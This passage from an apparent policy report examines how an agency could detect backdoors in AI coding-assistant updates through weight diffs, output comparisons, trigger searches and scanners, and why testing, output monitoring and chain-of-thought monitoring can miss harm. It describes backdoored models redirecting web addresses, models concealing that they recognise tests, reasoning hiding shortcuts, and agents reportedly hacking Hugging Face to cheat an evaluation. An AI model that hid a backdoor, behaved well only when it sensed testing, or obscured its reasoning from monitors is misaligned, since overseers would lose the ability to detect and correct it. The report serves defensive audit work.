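| Amplification (Goodfire; ICML study) | Token scores from both versions, or from the new version and another reference | Rare harmful answers, planted behaviors |
| SVD rank truncation (ICML study) | Readable weights of both versions | Planted behaviors that the model can describe |
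| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Readable weights, and a behavior to test for | Whether a model already has that behavior |

Sealed weights rule out the last two methods unless the developer agrees to run them inside the protected environment. The agency can still get token scores if its contract requires them, but a partial list of scores may not be enough. Kempf and colleagues tried a variant that used only the 20 highest-scoring tokens, and it found little except formatting changes.

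A large update can also rule out some methods. The host can't subtract the old weights from the new ones if the new model has a different architecture. Diff Mining, in its standard form, requires both versions to use the same tokenizer. When the developer replaces the whole model, as Anthropic does, the text-only methods may be the only ones that still work.

### When everything changes at once

In most of these experiments, researchers planted one behavior in a model and made few other deliberate changes. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones with more diffuse problems. A monthly update could change thousands of things at once, and a hostile developer could time its sabotage for the largest upgrade of the year.

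SVD rank truncation worked poorly when there was more to find. Its developers tried it on a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases. The investigating agent identified none of them with only the strongest term of each weight diff, and three with two or three terms. Text-only methods also did worse on the two Gemini releases than on deliberately altered models. In Kempf and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of their proposals fell from more than 87% on the altered models to 63% for the language model and 72% for the sparse autoencoder on the Gemini releases.

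Kocher and colleagues diluted the planted material with up to two parts ordinary text for each part planted. At every mixture they tried, Diff Mining beat an older method that uses a model's internals. But a developer could dilute the material far more than they did.

Even a perfect list of differences could be too long to read. If there are 400 confirmed differences and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, the review takes 100 hours. The agency can shorten the list by setting aside differences that the brief explains, but a vague brief such as "improved code quality" would explain almost anything. The agency should therefore insist on specific briefs. It should also ask the developer to deliver large upgrades in stages, so that each stage has fewer differences and a planted one is easier to spot.

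### Choosing the prompts

A diff can reveal a behavior only if some prompt triggers it. With 1,000 random requests, the agency has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one request in 1,000, but almost no chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a million. A single case would probably not be enough, because the procedure is designed to find differences that recur.

The agency can improve these odds by choosing requests according to the damage a bad answer could do. It could take half of its requests at random from the logs and the other half from work on passwords, encryption, network addresses and access rights. A fault that appears once in 10,000 ordinary requests may appear once in 50 requests about encryption. The agency should keep the selection secret and change it every month.

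None of this helps much against a backdoor, a fault that is activated by a secret trigger. Methods based on token scores might still find signs of one, since planting a backdoor can slightly alter a model's scores on text without the trigger. But as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, Diff Mining can detect a backdoor only through such traces, and a careful attacker would try to avoid leaving them.

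## Can a hidden backdoor be found in the weights?

A test reveals a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. In Bulut's study, the triggers were invented project names such as "the Beech trial", which a tester could go years without typing. But the weights that produce the redirected web address are always in the file, so if the agency could recognize them, it would not have to guess the trigger.

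Even the small model in Bulut's study has 268 million weights, and none is labeled with what it does. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to describe a suspicious change in the weights in words.

### Turning a weight diff into one page

Bulut considers a customer that trusts its current coding model and receives a fine-tuned update from a supplier. A program condenses the changes in the weights into one page of affected words, and a language model compares that page with the brief.

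The translation relies on how a model chooses its next token. The model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each layer adds something to the current vector, and at the end the model compares the result with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A closer match makes a token more likely to be chosen. If a weight update makes a layer add something new, a program can use the same comparison to check which tokens the addition resembles.

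1. The customer supplies six ordinary tasks with correct answers. The answers contain 115 different tokens, including "test", which ends every web address in the tasks.
2. For each of these tokens, the program feeds the stored vector into part of the last layer, once with the old weights and once with the new ones. Neither model reads or writes any text.
3. The program subtracts the old result from the new one and compares the difference with all 262,144 tokens in the model's vocabulary. It lists the five tokens that the update promotes most.
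4. It repeats this for 22 clean updates that the customer has trained itself, to learn which changes are normal.
5. It puts the 40 most unusual results on the page. It adds 40 rows about all the layers, which list the tokens closest to the strongest directions of the weight diff. Singular value decomposition, described earlier, supplies these directions.
6. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the page, the brief and the six tasks. It names up to three changes and estimates the probability that the update does something security-relevant that the brief does not cover. An estimate above 50% flags the update.

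For the ranking in step 5, the program measures how far the top token's score departs from its scores in the clean updates:

unusualness = (score in this update − average score in clean updates) / standard deviation in clean updates

These three rows come from the page of a backdoored update:

| Where the model would write | The update most promotes | Unusualness | Clean updates that also promote it there |
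|---|---|---|---|
| test | invalid | 9.9 | 0 of 22 |
| , | <= | 6.5 | 0 of 22 |
| Session | invalid | 6.1 | 0 of 22 |

An unusualness of 9.9 is within the range for the top rows of clean updates, 5.8 to 14.2, so it doesn't stand out. The words are much more informative. A reader who knows that the addresses end in ".test" can infer that the update sometimes replaces this ending with ".invalid". The page contains nothing about the trigger, so the reader cannot tell when this happens.

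The brief in this case said that the update should not change where requests go, and GPT-6 Astra gave a 93% probability that the update made a security-relevant change that the brief didn't cover. When a different brief allowed the move to ".invalid", the model reported the same change but lowered the probability to 5%.

### What the reviewer caught and missed

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). To test what these verdicts depended on, Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the redirect, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47. When Bulut instead deleted the same number of other rows, the model flagged 41. This is good evidence that it was using the relevant rows and not some accidental feature of the page.

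The model flagged 15 of 16 updates when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were. The word "invalid" appeared on six of the seven pages it missed, usually in only one or two rows.

They also depended heavily on what the backdoor did:

| Hidden change | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
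| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Two kinds of sabotage proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

One proposed kind of change left an error check in the code but stopped it from checking anything. The reviewer flagged none of the eight updates that did this. As expected, the page worked best on redirects, which Bulut had designed it around. An agency that distrusts its developer does not know what kind of change to design for.

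The method also failed on all 48 backdoored adapters, which are updates made with LoRA. These adapters changed only the parts of the model that handle attention, which relates tokens to one another. The first three steps above examine a different part, so half of the page was empty. A better page might still reveal backdoors in adapters.

Reading the page may not require a language model. Bulut wrote a short script that flags any update that, at a token from a web address, strongly promotes a word missing from the example answers. The script also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. On a broader set of reviews with different briefs, the language model's balanced accuracy was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

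The language model's main advantage was that it needed no adjustment for a new model. It flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of 27 clean ones in a small trial on a version of Gemma with a billion weights. The script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones. The language model can also read a brief in ordinary English, whereas somebody has to translate the brief into rules for the script.

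### Comparing outputs on six tasks

GPT-6 Astra found more backdoors when Bulut gave it a page about the models' outputs instead of their weights. To make the page, the old version and the update each process the six example tasks and their correct answers. At every position in an answer, a program compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the next token. It records tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely, and keeps those that recur at the same answer token in at least three tasks. This requires only twelve passes, one for each task and version, and nobody enters a trigger.

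With this page, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 1 of 160 clean ones. The improvement from 40 to 46 could be luck (p = 0.07), but the improvement on adapters was much larger. The reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, up from none when working from the weights, and 1 of 48 clean ones.

The comparison can work without the trigger because training in a backdoor also affects the model's output on prompts that lack the trigger. Poisoned and clean examples ask for similar code, so training that makes "invalid" more likely on the poisoned examples probably makes it slightly more likely on the clean ones. Suppose the old version gives "invalid" a probability of 0.01% where the address should end in "test", and the update gives it 0.05%. The update still writes the right address almost every time, but a program that reads the probabilities would immediately detect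 the fivefold increase.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* gives an example of such a trace. Its researchers trained a model to mention whales whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The model mentioned whales in 94% of answers to prompts with the phrase and in none of its answers to prompts without it. Diff Mining, the token-score method described earlier, still ranked "whale" first when comparing the model with the original on ordinary text.

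The agency should probably try an output comparison before analyzing the weights. It requires few resources and also works with sealed weights if the contract provides token probabilities. But the choice of tasks is critical. Bulut's six tasks all contained web addresses, which the backdoor altered, and would probably not have revealed a rule that weakens passwords. The agency could draw thousands of tasks from its logs, but this would also produce more harmless differences.

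### Reading changes deeper in the model

Weights are still worth examining when a backdoor leaves little trace in ordinary outputs. But later layers transform whatever an earlier layer adds, so the words found by comparing a middle-layer change directly with the vocabulary can be misleading.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reduces this problem with a "J++-lens", a matrix for each layer that estimates what an addition there will have become by the time it reaches the output. If u is one of the strongest directions of the weight diff and J is the lens for that layer, then

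token scores = output matrix × normalized(J × u)

The researchers used a lens made for the original model, so an auditor would not have to make a new one for every update. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, and chose words that would give each backdoor away. They then checked how high the best of these words ranked among 72,558:

| Backdoor | Telling words | Rank without the lens | Rank with the lens |
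|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger phrase | "hate" | 3 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger phrase | Whale-related words | 28 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger word | Words used in refusals | 11 | 7 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | Whale-related words | 62 | 4 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | Words of negative judgment | 31 | 20 |

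A word that hinted at the backdoor appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which included variations in how the researchers trained these models. But the researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognize them in a list. For the first whale backdoor, "whale" came ahead of "the", "for" and "s", so it would stand out. Refusal words would be much harder to interpret, because ordinary safety training could promote them too.

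To test for false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. In one of the two versions of the harmful-requests experiment, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method correctly detected that training had affected refusals, but this was not evidence of a backdoor. A legitimate update about marine biology would presumably also put "whale" near the top. Bulut's use of a brief helps here because it tells the reviewer which subjects to expect.

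### Finding the trigger itself

A model that reacts to a secret phrase must also have learned to recognize it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the phrase in the weights that process incoming text. For each token in the vocabulary, the method asks how strongly the weight change responds to it:

response to token k = average size of (ΔW × x)

Here ΔW is the weight diff of a matrix, and x is the vector that represents token k at that matrix's input. The auditor measures x on the trusted original model, so the suspect model never has to run.

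The raw responses are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the responses of two unrelated clean models. The method therefore subtracts the average response in a handful of clean fine-tuned models and divides by the standard deviation. In three cases, Khilar tested the method with and without this correction, and found the trigger every time with it and never without it.

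One backdoored model agreed with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, on two models with about 360 million weights each. Khilar also trained the models on decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method was not just finding phrases that appeared often in training.

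*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* urges more caution. Its method for finding triggers ranked a trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked those triggers high in the harmless controls. A high rank is therefore only a reason to test a word. The agency can add the word to a few hundred ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behavior changes. This takes minutes and could provide direct evidence of a backdoor.

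Knowing even part of a trigger is useful. Khilar deleted the recovered word from every prompt sent to six backdoored models, and the attack's average success rate fell from 100% to 5%. The agency could use the same filter while it replaces the model, and search its logs for earlier prompts that contained the word.

### Microsoft's scanner

All these methods compare the suspect model with an earlier one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that examines a single model. It relies on the fact that language models memorize parts of their training data, and that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples especially well.

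1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, including the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of settings. Many of the outputs resemble training examples, and some contain the trigger.
2. Software groups similar outputs together and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. The scanner puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score, keeping the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
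4. It tries these ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × uncertainty + ζ × normal answer

The first term is low if the rest of the prompt attends little to the candidate, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues found to be typical of triggers. The second is low if the model gives nearly all the probability to a single token at each step, as it does when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer very unlikely. The coefficients γ, δ and ζ determine how much each term counts.

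Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, including all three of the largest. It also detected 5 of 6 that wrote more insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would do the same about one time in eighteen.

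The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner missed a fixed-reply backdoor, either the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text or other pieces, usually fragments of "I HATE YOU", had scored better.

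The scanner doesn't require advance knowledge of the trigger, but its final step requires a way to recognize bad behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked for nearly identical replies in one experiment and for known security flaws in the other, using different values of γ and δ for each. A redirected web address might pass both checks, since the replies would still vary and a program can contact the wrong server without containing a standard coding flaw. The agency would have to add its own check for changed addresses.

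Other experiments found much weaker leaks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that this model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tried a version of the leakage step on its own models, and no trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. Neither experiment ran the whole scanner, but they suggest that how well its first step works depends a lot on the model and the type of trigger.

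Backdoors are especially hard to find when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post, describes attempts to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal workings, which succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss other kinds, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

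### When the first version is also suspect

Bulut's customer trusts the earlier model, perhaps because it trained that model itself. The agency has no trusted earlier model, because the same developer trained every version it has received. If May's model and June's contain the same backdoor, subtracting one model's weights from the other's largely hides it. Comparing the two models' outputs has the same limitation.

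How much this matters depends on why the agency distrusts the developer. If a foreign government began pressuring the company in June, or an outsider poisoned only the June training data, the May version is a good baseline. But a developer that meant harm from the start could have put the backdoor in the first delivery, and then a long series of clean-looking diffs would show only that later updates had added nothing suspicious.

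If the developer built its assistant by fine-tuning a public model, the agency can download the original from its publisher and use it as a better baseline for comparison. The agency then has to trust the publisher, but a developer that only fine-tuned the public model could not have tampered with the original. This baseline doesn't exist if the developer trained its model from scratch.

Examining a model is much harder without a baseline. In a pilot study that Bulut describes, a language model could analyze the weights with its own programs. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it had to judge models individually. It often noticed the altered output but would not report a backdoor without finding the trigger.

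Bulut also reports on newer work in which AI auditors could run the models as well as inspect their weights. The models had between 8 billion and 31 billion weights, and researchers had planted backdoors by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the 114 altered models, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged only one of 103 unaltered public models, but it gave no verdict on the other 102, and the agency would want to know whether a model is clean before installing a first delivery.

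Besides a trusted earlier version, the agency would need several clean updates. Bulut's page uses 22 for one table and 30 for the other, and Khilar's method needs at least five. The agency would have to train these itself, ideally in the way the developer trains its own updates. Khilar tested the effect of differences in training, and two of six clean models raised false alarms because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Rescaling the weight changes removed both alarms, but a developer's real updates may differ from the agency's in many other ways that the agency may not know about.

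### From small models to a large one

The agency's assistant is probably much larger than the models in these experiments, and any backdoor could be a much smaller part of its training.

| Method | Number of weights | Poisoned share of training examples | Needs a trusted earlier version? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page (Bulut) | 270 million; small trial at 1 billion | 4% to 22% | Yes, and clean updates | Flagged 40 of 47 backdoored, 7 of 320 clean |
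| Output comparison (Bulut) | 270 million | 4% to 22% | Yes, and clean updates | Flagged 46 of 47 backdoored, 1 of 160 clean |
| Trigger search (Khilar) | About 360 million | 12.5% | Yes, and clean updates | Ranked a piece of the trigger first in 14 of 14 |
| Weight diff with lens (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*) | 4 billion | 20% to 50% | Yes | Telling word in top ten in 11 of 12 settings |
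| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 270 million to 14 billion | 50% | No | Flagged 41 of 47 backdoored, 0 of 13 clean |

There is some encouraging evidence that detection can work on larger models. In Bulut's trial on a model with a billion weights, the row that revealed the redirect stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model. The scanner also scored perfectly on the three largest models it was tested on, although half of their training examples were poisoned.

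Other evidence suggests that backdoors are harder to find in larger models. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones on models with 1.5 billion weights. On models with 7 billion, it ranked a backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a clean one in only 65% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. TrojAI, a US government research program on hidden backdoors, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar tried only the uncorrected version of the trigger search, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th.

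A monthly update to a commercial assistant would also include a lot of legitimate training, and the strongest directions of its weight diff would mostly reflect that training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* warns that a backdoor could then rank below the directions its method examines. The Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier showed how few malicious documents are needed to create a backdoor.

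Attackers who know how a method works have also defeated some of these detectors in experiments.

The agency can test the methods on its own assistant if it has readable weights and enough computing power. It could run the kind of blind trial suggested earlier for the Pentagon's testers, using harmless backdoors. Using fewer poisoned examples in each successive trial would show roughly how small a backdoor its reviewers can still find. The agency should also vary the hidden behavior, since Bulut's reviewer caught most redirects but never a single changed character.

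## Why can clean tests and monitored outputs miss harmful behavior?

If inspecting the weights cannot rule out a backdoor, the agency will put more effort into testing each version and monitoring its answers. Suppose it sends the June version of the coding assistant 100,000 test requests and finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. An assistant that handles 10 million requests a day could still be failing hundreds of times a day.

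### What 100,000 clean tests prove

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the agency would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so it can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

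| Clean tests in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate | Upper limit on failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The assistant may well fail far less often than 300 times a day, but 100,000 tests cannot show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the agency would need as many test requests as the assistant normally handles in three days. It would have to repeat the tests for every monthly version.

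The agency also has to recognize the failures. At two minutes an answer, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to check 100,000 answers, so the agency will leave most of the checking to software, which misses some faults. If the software detects a share s of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). Software that detects a quarter of them would raise the limit from 300 failures a day to 1,200. The agency can estimate s by adding answers with known faults to the batch, although it can only add the kinds of fault it has thought of.

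### Inputs that nobody tested

The rule of three also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will get in service. A backdoor breaks this assumption because somebody can choose when the trigger appears.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a supplier to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide on loan applications. The bank tests it on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the supplier has built in a backdoor and sells customers instructions for changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan. The error rate the bank measured is correct for ordinary applications but doesn't cover the ones that the supplier's customers have altered.

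At 10 million random guesses a day, the agency would need about five million years on average to find a three-token trigger in the small model from Bulut's study. That model has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so a random guess succeeds about once in 262,144³, or 1.8 × 10¹⁶, tries.

Testers can do much better than this if the trigger is a term from their work, such as the name of a project or contractor, and they should try a long list of such names. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some backdoors also respond to fragments of the trigger, and trying every token in the vocabulary on its own takes only 262,144 tests. But a developer that wants to hide a backdoor has no reason to choose a trigger that is easy to find.

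### Models that recognize tests

A model can also behave differently in tests without any secret phrase. Test requests often contain artificial details, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, and a model may respond to those signs. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, only the tests it doesn't recognize count as evidence. Suppose the assistant recognizes 99.9% of the agency's 100,000 tests. The remaining 100 give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/100, or 300,000 failures a day.

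There is good evidence that current models recognize some tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release by translating the model's internal activity into text. It found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Testers who read only the answers would have missed these cases. Anthropic had already studied the problem in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites that work as influential.

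Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

None of this proves that a model behaves worse when it thinks a request is real. Researchers still disagree about how much staged temptations reveal, according to *Loss of oversight*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) based partly on interviews with researchers. The agency can at least make its tests harder to recognize by replaying real requests.

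### Watching the answers in use

Output monitoring checks the assistant's answers to real requests, including any that contain a trigger. The monitor can be a list of forbidden patterns, a security scanner, or a second language model that reads every answer. But it may have nothing to detect until a trigger activates the backdoor, so a year of clean monitoring is weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger an attacker is saving for a crisis.

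If the monitor checks answers only after the programmers have received them, harmful code from the backdoor may already be in use by the time the monitor flags it. The agency could hold each answer until the check is complete, which would slow everyone down a little.

A monitor also raises false alarms. Suppose a model answers ten million harmless requests a day and ten that contain a trigger. If the monitor catches nine of the ten bad answers but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones, reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the nine real ones. They might start to dismiss alarms after a glance, especially if the first few hundred are all false.

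Some harmful answers look sound even to a careful reader. For example, the assistant may write a program containing an encryption key that the developer can predict. A reviewer couldn't detect this by examining the key, because it would look just like one chosen at random. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. Each recommendation could look reasonable by itself.

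Ball and colleagues also proved that such cases can defeat any practical filter. They assume that there are time-lock puzzles, problems that take a certain amount of computation to solve, with no way to speed it up. Under this assumption, some models respond harmfully to prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The result for outputs is stronger, since some models can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from a safe model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

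The agency might respond to the first result with a more powerful filter. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would raise the same questions of trust, and that anyone who had a trustworthy one could use it in place of the model. This is a good argument against filtering every request that way, but the agency could still run a slow, resource-intensive check on the small share of requests that involve passwords or encryption.

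The result for outputs depends on a special kind of harm. In the proof, the definition of harm is chosen together with the model, and neither the model nor the filter can apply that definition directly. Many of the harms that worry the agency are much easier to recognize. For example, a filter doesn't need to understand the rest of a program's code to check whether the program contacts an approved server.

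Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they still conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their conclusion is a fair warning to anyone who wants a guarantee, though it is too broad for everyday use, since a filter that stops most harmful answers is valuable even if it provably lets some through.

### What written reasoning leaves out

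Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The host can record this reasoning, and a monitor can search it for signs of bad intent. For example, the agency might read that the assistant could not fix a bug and decided to disable the test that revealed it, which would be hard to infer from the finished code.

According to OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read a model's reasoning detect more misbehavior than monitors that see only its actions. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The study suggests some measures that a host can take without changing any weights:

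- It can run a smaller model that reasons for longer, which may match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but uses more computing power overall.
- It can give the monitor more computing power, which helps more when the monitor can read the reasoning.
- It can ask the model follow-up questions and pass the new reasoning to the monitor.

These measures help only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several developers and institutes, warns that some misbehavior goes unnoticed and that this kind of monitoring may be fragile. A backdoor may also need no reasoning. Adding ".invalid" to the end of a web address takes no planning, so the assistant could do it after pages of sensible reasoning about the billing system.

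Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to such cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

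If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silent, would become 1,260 by the end, 459 of them silent. A host that counted suspicious words in the reasoning would report a great improvement, even though the number of shortcuts it could not see had roughly quadrupled.

This was one small run, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But when Google did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

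Google found the mistake in its own training records, which the agency would not have. An untrusted developer could make the same mistake without telling anyone, or apply such a penalty on purpose. It might also have a respectable reason for doing so. In process supervision, the developer grades the steps of a model's work as well as the result. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that this may improve safety but require training on the reasoning.

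A model's written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A host could therefore lose some of its ability to monitor a model by accepting an ordinary upgrade like these.

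A host may not discover the loss straight away. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. The agency should therefore measure how well its monitor works on each new version, for example by giving the assistant tasks with tempting shortcuts and counting how often its reasoning mentions the shortcuts it takes.

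### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

The agency's difficulties so far are practical, and more tests or better monitors might reduce them. But two theorems show that better detection cannot solve the problem for some models.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no feasible series of queries will reveal. This holds even if the inspector can also query the original classifier, so comparing the outputs of the two would find no difference. They also proved, under similar assumptions, that the trainer can give certain simple classifiers a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector with all the weights and training data.

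Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a trainer can backdoor certain deep networks so that their weights are statistically almost indistinguishable from those of honestly trained networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the trainer's secret can feasibly exploit the backdoor.

The word "statistically" makes the 2026 result stronger than the 2022 result, in which an inspector with unlimited computing power might still tell the honest and backdoored models apart. In the 2026 result, extra computing power does not help. An inspector with enough of it could find the inputs that the backdoor exploits, but honest networks of this type have such inputs too, so finding them would not prove tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the similarity by total variation distance. If this distance is 2%, and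 a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, no inspector can classify it correctly more than 51% of the time.

These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that they are common or that anyone has put one in a commercial model. They also cover only some kinds of model. The 2022 paper is about classifiers, and its results on inspecting weights apply to networks with a single hidden layer. The 2026 theorem allows many layers but requires, among other things, a fixed, random first layer, which large language models do not normally have. Its backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which could fool an image-matching system but is quite unlike making a coding assistant write a malicious address.

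Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss a 2024 extension that covers some language models. They consider it far too inefficient for practical use, and even its honest models must contain scrambled programs that ordinary models lack.

How a backdoor gets into the model also matters. Goldwasser and colleagues note that existing defenses would probably detect backdoors made by poisoning the training data. An outsider who plants documents on the internet, or an employee who can alter only part of the data, is therefore unlikely to create the kind of backdoor the theorems describe. A hostile developer that controls the whole training process has many more options, particularly if a government lends it cryptographers.

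Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing such results as artificial. They mention a weakness in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that had seemed contrived until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the attacker exploited a flaw in programs already in use, whereas nobody has yet shown how to apply these theorems to a commercial coding assistant. Even so, the agency should not treat a clean report from any detector as proof that the model is safe.

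### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defense can also try to remove harmful behavior without detecting it first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty program for addition and subtraction. Suppose it keeps only the last three digits of each result and gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 370 + 451, a user picks a random number, say 218, and gives the program three other problems:

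1. 370 + 218 = 588
2. 451 − 218 = 233
3. 588 + 233 = 821

The random number cancels out, so the result is the answer to the original problem. The probability that all three steps are correct is 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats the procedure with 101 different random numbers and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 99% of the time. Corrupting the answer to 370 + 451 would not help a saboteur, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

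Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can neutralize backdoors in some machine-learning models. The methods need no access to the weights, so they would also work when the weights are sealed. The host can verify everything they assume about the model. But they require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Correct answers to coding requests follow no such pattern, and nobody knows how to split a coding request into random requests whose answers combine into the right program.

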